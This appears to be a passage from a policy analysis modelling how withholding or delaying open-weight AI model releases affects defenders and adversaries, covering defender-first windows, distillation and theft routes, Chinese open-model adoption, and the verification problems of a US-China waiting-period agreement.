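Providers can also shorten defenders' wait. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives security workers a more permissive model after verifying their identity. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has described extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. If such programmes raised the defenders' rate to 2 a year, release would add 0.14 to defenders at one year, against 0.39 for adversaries, so withholding the weights would mostly hold back adversaries. This works only if the hosted model will do what defenders need,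 and the hosted models that Hugging Face tried during the July attack would not.

Withholding American weights doesn't hold back a government that already has an equivalent model, though it may leave American defenders with worse tools. A waiting period on Chinese weights probably wouldn't hold back the Chinese state either, since the laboratory that has them is in China.

### What closing one route achieves

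Most of the proposed measures close a single route to a substitute. A group stops waiting when it gets a substitute by any route, so if the routes are independent, its total rate of getting one is the sum of the rates for each route.

Commey doesn't divide the adversaries' 0.95 among routes, and nobody has the data to do so. In an invented split that illustrates the arithmetic, their own development and rival releases account for 0.60, distillation for 0.25 and theft for 0.10.

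| Routes closed | Remaining rate | Average wait | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 12.6 months | – |
| Theft | 0.85 | 14.1 months | 1.5 months |
| Distillation | 0.70 | 17.1 months | 4.5 months |
| Both | 0.60 | 20.0 months | 7.4 months |

Closing both the distillation and theft routes adds more than the sum of the two separate gains (6.0 months), because losing a route matters more when fewer others are left. For the same reason, perfect security achieves little by itself while the larger routes stay open. With this split, even stopping both completely could not push the average wait past 20 months.

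Ending distillation may also slow defenders. Many of them get their substitute by downloading an open-weight model, and the laboratory that made it may have relied on distillation. If distillation accounts for 0.25 of the defenders' rate of 0.70, ending it would cut that rate to 0.45 and lengthen their average wait by 9.5 months, compared with 4.5 months for adversaries. How much distillation contributes is disputed, so the effect could be much smaller for both groups. But anyone who wants to stop distillation to protect the public should check what defenders would use instead.

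Protection against theft doesn't hold back defenders, because thieves rarely publish what they steal. The gain in this example is only a month and a half, but all of it comes from delaying adversaries.

### Whether defenders finish in time

A defender-first window gives defenders early access, which protects people only once the defenders have found the flaws and deployed the fixes. The window succeeds if they do this before it closes and before adversaries find a substitute.

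Let *m* be the rate at which defenders finish and *s* the rate at which adversaries find a substitute. The chance that defenders finish at about time *u* is proportional to *m*e^(−*mu*), and the chance that adversaries are still waiting at that time is e^(−*su*). Multiplying the two and adding up over all times from 0 to *t* gives

P = *m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*t*))

The second factor approaches 1 as the window gets longer, so the chance cannot exceed *m*/(*m* + *s*). The table uses the baseline *s* of 0.95 and two possible deployment rates.

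| Window | Defenders need six months on average (*m* = 2) | Defenders need three months on average (*m* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15% | 27% |
| Three months | 35% | 57% |
| Six months | 52% | 74% |
| Twelve months | 64% | 80% |
| No limit | 68% | 81% |

With a six-month window and slow defenders, the chance of success is 52%. Doubling the window raises it to 64%, doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 74%, and halving the adversaries' rate raises it to 57%. If these rates are anywhere near right, testing and installing patches faster helps more than the same proportional change in the window or the adversaries' rate. Commey gives a bleaker example, in which defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months. A one-year window then succeeds 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely adds almost nothing.

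The formula treats *m* as fixed, but a longer deadline may make people work more slowly. The software industry has long had a similar arrangement, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor and waits before telling the public. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a planner who sets this waiting period and a vendor who decides when to release the patch. The vendor typically patches later than would be best for society, so the planner does better to shorten the period to get an earlier patch. A longer period doesn't always produce a better patch. Defenders could also slow down if given a longer defender-first window. If extending it from six months to twelve slowed them from a rate of 2 to 1.2, the chance of success would fall from 52% to 49%.

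During Anthropic's Project Glasswing, only some firms had access to Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 large American firms that received the model with Chinese and Russian technology firms that could not. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to the others, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of these firms' newly disclosed flaws a month, both before and after the launch. So attackers don't seem to have used the extra disclosures, although the counts are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

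Mosk also found some benefit to software outside the programme. After the launch, independent researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. This partly answers the complaint that working with a few partners leaves everyone else's software unchecked. However, part of the shift may have started before the launch, and these researchers had only public models.

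The firms that Anthropic shut out, such as Huawei and Lenovo, are also defenders, because they patch routers and laptops used around the world. An ownership rule meant to hold back the Chinese state also makes it harder for them to secure those devices.

### A window with no rival route

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) view windows more favourably in *The Oracle's Gambit*. In their game, a laboratory decides when to release a new model, and a defender and an attacker then race over the same software flaws in weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. The attacker needs only to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the published patch. The defender has more steps to complete, so giving both sides a better model doesn't help the defender much. When both sides moved together from GPT-4o to Mythos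 Preview, attacks became about a quarter more frequent and the defender was hardly better off.

Withholding the model from everyone does no better, because it also leaves the two sides level. The defender gains when it has the new model and the attacker doesn't. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the laboratory's best choice was a 24-week window, which made attacks about a fifth less frequent than under immediate public release.

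The best length for the window is much less certain than the preference for having one. It depends on the cost of delay to the laboratory, which Landolt and colleagues could not measure, so they varied it. The best length also halves to 12 weeks if the two sides race over one flaw instead of two. The success rates are estimates that five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, made from benchmark results. When Landolt and colleagues varied those estimates within the range of the experts' disagreement, some window beat the alternatives in 80 to 95% of trials.

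The attacker in this game can't get the new model until the laboratory releases it. This assumption, the main difference from Commey, raises the window's chance of success. Under the window formula with *m* = 2, a 168-day window succeeds about 60% of the time if adversaries have no route of their own, and about 50% if they find substitutes at the baseline rate.

For defenders who can use the closed model, the delay already measured for open-weight models is roughly as long as that window.

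### When publishing the weights does less harm

Commey also asks how quickly adversaries must find substitutes before broad release is better than controlled access, where the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model. In a simplified case where harm rises in proportion to capability, release looks better the faster adversaries find substitutes, because withholding the model then denies them less.

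Let *L* be the net loss from publishing if adversaries had no other route, and *K* the harm they would do if they had the capability from the first day onwards. Write θ for *L*/*K*, and let ρ be the discount rate, which makes harm in later years count for less. Release is then better once the adversaries' rate exceeds

λ* = ρ × θ/(1 − θ)

With the paper's ρ of 0.35, a θ of 0.7 gives a threshold of 0.82 a year, which the baseline adversaries exceed at 0.95. A θ of 0.8 raises the threshold to 1.4, well above their rate. A small disagreement about how much harm opportunists would do, or how much worse an irreversible mistake is, can therefore reverse the conclusion. If θ is 1 or more, controlled access is better however fast adversaries are, and if publishing does no net harm even when adversaries have no other route, release is always better.

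*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) found something similar for software flaws, using a game between vendors, users and a hacker. In this game, disclosing a flaw can be the best policy only when it costs the hacker little to search for unknown flaws.

The fuller version of Commey's model compares four policies and treats large capability gaps as disproportionately harmful. A welfare score closer to zero is better. The last column shows how often each policy was best across 2,048 combinations of 13 uncertain inputs.

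| Policy | Welfare at baseline | Share of combinations where best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The delay window performs slightly better than the alternatives in the baseline case. Its best length was 1.72 years, but the model capped it at two, so Commey warns against treating that figure as a recommendation. Safeguards do well because they deter some opportunists, even though skilled users can remove them.

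The shares count combinations that the modeller chose, so they aren't probabilities. Widening the range of each input raised the share of combinations in which controlled access was best from 7.7% to 32.3%. The harm that opportunists do had a larger effect than the speed of sophisticated adversaries. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest quarter. Its share fell only from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of the range for adversaries to 12.9% in the fastest. In this model, how many people would misuse an AI model they could download matters more than whether China would get the capability anyway, though much of the public argument is about the latter.

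### Where the model is weakest

Commey treats the baseline rates as illustrations, since nobody has measured either of them. Which rate is higher is also an assumption. Microsoft and Cisco had Mythos Preview before most state agencies had anything like it, though there are plausible reasons why a state agency would find a substitute sooner than a small hospital.

The assumption that the waits are independent fits open-weight models badly, because adversaries, defenders and opportunists can all download published weights on the same day. If comparable open weights arrived after six months on average, the rate for anyone able to run them would be at least 2 a year. Any single developer's release would then add at most 0.14 to each group at one year, though it could still add up to 0.61 at three months. The opportunists' gain of nearly 1 in the earlier table applies only if nobody else publishes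 a comparable model.

A constant chance of success is also unrealistic for some routes. A thief might succeed on the first day, but a laboratory that has to train its own model can't. If most adversaries depend on training, the first few months of a window are safer than the formula implies.

In the model, access is also all or nothing, but a substitute can be good enough for one job and useless for another, and many people who download weights lack the chips to run them. In an extension, Commey adds a lag between publication and effective use. Immediate release with safeguards then beats a window only if defenders start using the weights sooner than sophisticated adversaries do, which may be hard for volunteers without a data centre.

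### What data would fix the rates

Under the exponential assumption, the estimated rate is the number of groups that found an adequate substitute divided by the total time all the groups spent waiting, including those still waiting when the study ends. If 40 small security teams waited a total of 50 years and 35 of them found an adequate model, their estimated rate would be 0.70 a year.

By the usual two-standard-error test, a study would need to observe about 86 successes in each group to tell 0.70 from 0.95. A survey of defenders could manage this, but no study is going to observe 86 hostile agencies and criminal groups acquiring substitutes. The adversaries' rate will probably have to come from partial evidence, such as when a new ability first appears in attacks, or providers' records of how quickly banned users return.

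Deployment speed should be easier to measure. Landolt and colleagues use an industry estimate that software companies take 63 days on average to deal with a flaw. Taken alone, that would mean a deployment rate of 5.8 a year and an 83% chance of success in a six-month window. But defenders also have to find the flaw and get users to install the fix. Mosk's public records show when vendors published fixes, not when users installed them. Companies that push updates automatically have the installation dates and could publish them for flaws found with early access. Without such figures, as *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* points out, the public can't tell whether a closed model reduced the total security work or passed it on to the people who maintain the software.

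The opportunists matter most to the ranking of policies, and the least is known about them. A rough estimate could come from comparing attacks by unskilled people before and after an open release such as GLM-5.3, in countries or industries where few of them already had a good model. Commey also wants providers to record how often their safeguards block legitimate defensive work and how long it takes to get an exemption. Those records would show whether defenders who nominally have access to a closed model are still waiting.

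## Delay by one country or by several

An attacker with few resources can download published weights from a developer in any country. A waiting period that binds only American developers therefore lengthens the delay only if one of them would otherwise have published first.

If an American developer would publish weights matching a closed model after *A* months, and the fastest developer elsewhere would do so after *B* months, the delay is min(*A*, *B*). If the American developer waits *w* months longer, the delay becomes min(*A* + *w*, *B*). For example, if *A* is three and *B* is five, a three-month wait adds two months. On 3 December 2026, *A* was about six and *B* about three, so an American wait of any length would have added nothing.

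The claim that Chinese weights would fill the gap is therefore right for now, but it depends on which country's open models are ahead. Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that the best American open models led the best Chinese ones until late 2024 on both public rankings they used. An American rule that held back Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 might have lengthened the delay, though Mistral published a large model the same month. Such a rule would also matter if OpenAI or Anthropic decided to publish a frontier model, because Chinese developers would probably need months to match it.

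### Who uses Chinese open models

A delay could also change which country's models people build on. Chinese developers already lead in open-weight AI, though the size of the lead depends heavily on what is counted. The table uses Lambert and Brand's data, a Stanford analysis summarised in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, and figures from Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate* and *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

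| What is counted | Period | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All downloads from Hugging Face | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | The Decoder |
| Downloads from Hugging Face | A more recent year | 41% | Just Security |
| Downloads of about 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | Lambert and Brand |
| Open-weight use in scientific papers that relied on one model family | 2026 | 60.5% | *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* |
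| New models derived from an open model | February 2026 | 70% | Lambert and Brand |

Lambert and Brand counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models and 723 million of American ones by March 2026. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. In February, 69% of new derived models were based on Qwen and 11% on Meta's Llama.

Later counts are harder to compare. Hugging Face reported 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026, up to mid-August. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports more than 3 billion for Qwen in six months. Lambert and Brand counted 154 million Qwen downloads in February. At that rate, the six-month total would be about 920 million, so Rai's figure probably includes other kinds of model or other platforms. Counts of models built on Qwen also vary. Constellation Research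 quotes Hugging Face as finding 151,448, while Alibaba claims more than 300,000.

Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Any request for a model's files counts as a download, so automated software tests inflate the totals, while a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of people with it adds only one. Most downloads are of small models. According to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's summer report, models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads where the size is known, and models with over 100 billion account for 1%. Qwen's lead in downloads is therefore weak evidence of who publishes dangerous abilities first.

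The House committees' November investigation looked at three companies directly. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers to help with about 80,000 guest and host exchanges a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, would take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

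The committees also used data from OpenRouter. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American token requests there in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure excludes companies that run the weights themselves, as Airbnb does, and customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the true share could be higher or lower.

### Restraint, price or quality

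Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones when no American law required developers to delay release, so a mandatory delay can't be the cause. Voluntary restraint may have contributed, since the closed laboratories and, more recently, Meta did not release the weights of their best models.

Quality seems to have mattered more. Chinese open models took the lead in the rankings in late 2024 and in total downloads about eight months later. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, but it wasn't popular with developers. Among the most used open models on OpenRouter, Meta's share of tokens fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August.

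Price is the other main reason. Uren notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when companies buy access through an API. All three companies in the House investigation said they chose models based on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. But much of this difference is between closed and open models, so more American open models would reduce it.

People use good American open models when they can get them. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about 19 times as many downloads as that model a week after release and 20 times as many after six months. OpenAI had postponed the release by about three weeks, which evidently did little to reduce the model's use.

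A longer delay could have a larger effect. If Amazon had held Ergo back for 90 days, it would have reached users about 267 days behind the closed frontier instead of 177. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on the day Ergo came out. Just Security argues that restricting American open-weight releases would probably not slow China but would shift the world's use of open AI towards Chinese models. The adoption figures make this plausible, and DoorDash's six-month estimate suggests that some customers would be slow to switch back.

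The House chairmen instead recommend a national programme that gives American open-weight developers public computing power and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. That access would amount to authorised distillation. The programme would shorten the delay if it enabled an American developer to overtake Moonshot.

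### How slower closed releases shorten the delay

The White House review could shorten the delay by a month if it held up only closed models, and a longer wait would shorten it more. Suppose a closed laboratory finishes a model on 1 January and a follower can publish equally good weights on 1 May. If the laboratory releases its model on 1 April and the follower keeps its pace, the public sees a delay of one month instead of four.

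Followers that learn from released models would also slow down, so let *d* be the share of the laboratory's wait that is passed on to the follower. If the laboratory waits three months, the follower publishes 4 + 3*d* months after the model was finished, and the public delay is 1 + 3*d* months.

| How much of the wait the follower shares | Months from the model's completion to open weights | Delay seen by the public | Head start for defenders with access from 1 January |
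|---|---|---|---|
| None (*d* = 0) | 4 | 1 month | 4 months |
| Half (*d* = 0.5) | 5.5 | 2.5 months | 5.5 months |
| All (*d* = 1) | 7 | 4 months | 7 months |

Defenders with early access never lose time in this example, and they gain some if the follower depends on released models. Everyone else loses time unless the follower is delayed by the full wait too. A shorter public delay is therefore a bad sign for an ordinary software company, but not necessarily for the partners in a programme like Project Glasswing.

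Anthropic's partners had about five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Everyone else had about three months, counting from 9 June, when Anthropic first put a model of the same class on general sale.

Nobody has measured *d*. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation removes roughly half of the American lead, which suggests that followers depend heavily on released models. But while one laboratory waits, followers can keep distilling its previous model or a competitor's. Announcing a model also helps followers, even if they can't use it, by showing what is possible. So *d* is probably well below 1 unless all the leading closed laboratories wait together.

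A permanent slowdown would have a larger effect than a single late release. If closed models gain 15 points a year on some scale and open models trail by four months, the gap is five points. If closed models slowed to ten points a year and open models kept gaining 15, the gap would disappear in a year. Open models would probably slow as they approached the frontier, because their developers would have less to copy. Still, anyone who wants American laboratories to slow down for safety has to consider what Chinese laboratories would do in the meantime.

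### Who would have to take part

Amodei said in Anthropic's July statement that safety testing would have to be global. The same applies to a waiting period, because one developer outside the agreement can end the delay for everyone. If the United States and China agreed to wait eight months, but a developer elsewhere caught up and published its model's weights in seven, the delay would be seven months.

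A country needs to join only if its developers could publish comparable open-weight models within the agreed period. A short delay might need only the United States and China, while a delay of a year or two would need many more countries.

France's Mistral is the most obvious European candidate. It once led the open-model world, and European models were the basis for 58% of new derived models in January 2024, but only 4% by February 2026. Clubic's *La nouvelle route de la soie ?* says Mistral is torn between open and proprietary models and markets itself to European companies and public bodies as a "sovereign" alternative. Mistral signed the July letter against "premature restrictions", so it would probably resist a compulsory wait. It would also have a strong commercial reason to stay outside a Chinese-American agreement, since it could publish while its larger competitors waited. The European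 Union could remove that advantage by requiring the same wait of European developers, perhaps in exchange for a say in setting the thresholds.

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, where they could discuss such an agreement. Since then, they have taken their most important measures separately. In October, China proposed licences for its most advanced weights, and in November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips.

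Elly Rostoum, writing for the transatlantic think tank CEPA, wants the two countries to agree on testing standards, crisis hotlines, incident reporting, and "red lines" for catastrophic capabilities. Hotlines and incident reporting would be the easiest to agree on, because neither side would have to withhold anything, but they wouldn't lengthen the delay.

### What each side would have to verify

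An agreement on waiting periods would raise four questions about the other side:

- Has any of its developers published weights too early?
- When did the wait begin?
- Were its safety tests honest?
- What is it doing with the models it withholds?

Early publication is easy to detect, because weights on a public site have a date and anyone with enough chips can download them and test what the model can do. The agreement would resemble a ban on nuclear tests more than a limit on warheads, because each side could see a breach from outside. The threat of being caught could deter a developer, but once the weights were published, people would have copies before anyone noticed the breach, and the delay couldn't be restored. A developer could also post the weights anonymously, and its government could claim they had leaked.

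The start of the wait is harder to check. If it began when a laboratory first had the capability, the other side would have to trust the laboratory's date. Counting from a closed model's public release avoids this problem, but a laboratory could then postpone the start by keeping its model private.

Outsiders can check some safety tests if they can use the hosted model. British and American testers did this with Kimi K3 before its weights were due. Chinese testers would find this harder, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell to users in China. A reciprocal agreement would probably have to give each country's testing body access to the other's hosted models, and American companies would worry that the access could be used for distillation.

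Outsiders can't see how a government uses a model that its laboratories have finished but not published. Checking would require inspecting data centres or records of training runs, which neither country seems likely to allow in its military facilities. A joint waiting period covers only publication, so it doesn't need these checks and is easier to agree on. But it does nothing about Amodei's main fear, a secret military model.

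### Whether the two governments want the same thing

The two governments' interests overlap most clearly on biological weapons. A pandemic would reach both countries, and neither gains if an amateur can make a virus. Rostoum adds that a government so invested in its own survival is unlikely to release a catastrophic pathogen on purpose. That is probably true, but the danger from open weights is that a developer carelessly publishes a model that someone else misuses. China has a strong interest in preventing this, but it might still not let foreigners check its laboratories.

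There is some overlap on hacking too, which China's commerce ministry gave as a reason for its draft rule. The House Committee on Homeland Security describes breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Attackers could use the same tool against banks in China.

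But governments also hack, and each may prefer that the other's software stays unpatched. Chinese developers also say open weights help defenders. Zhipu said that releasing GLM-5.3 openly would make security defence a public resource, according to Global Times' *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google*. The American companies made a similar argument in their July letter.

The larger obstacle is that a joint delay would affect the two countries differently. Chinese laboratories use open weights to win users abroad, and the House committees say China's State Council has called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". The leading American laboratories sell closed models and would lose little from a rule on weights. Beijing could reasonably see the proposal as a way to protect those American laboratories, especially while Washington is trying to cut off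 China's supply of chips. Washington is also offering little restraint of its own, since by most accounts its review exempts at least American open-weight models, and the House chairmen want more of them.

An agreement limited to biology would avoid much of this, because few customers choose an open model for its knowledge of dangerous viruses. The two governments could require developers to leave such material out of training and test whether they had done so. A delay of several months would add little protection, since defences such as vaccines take years to develop.
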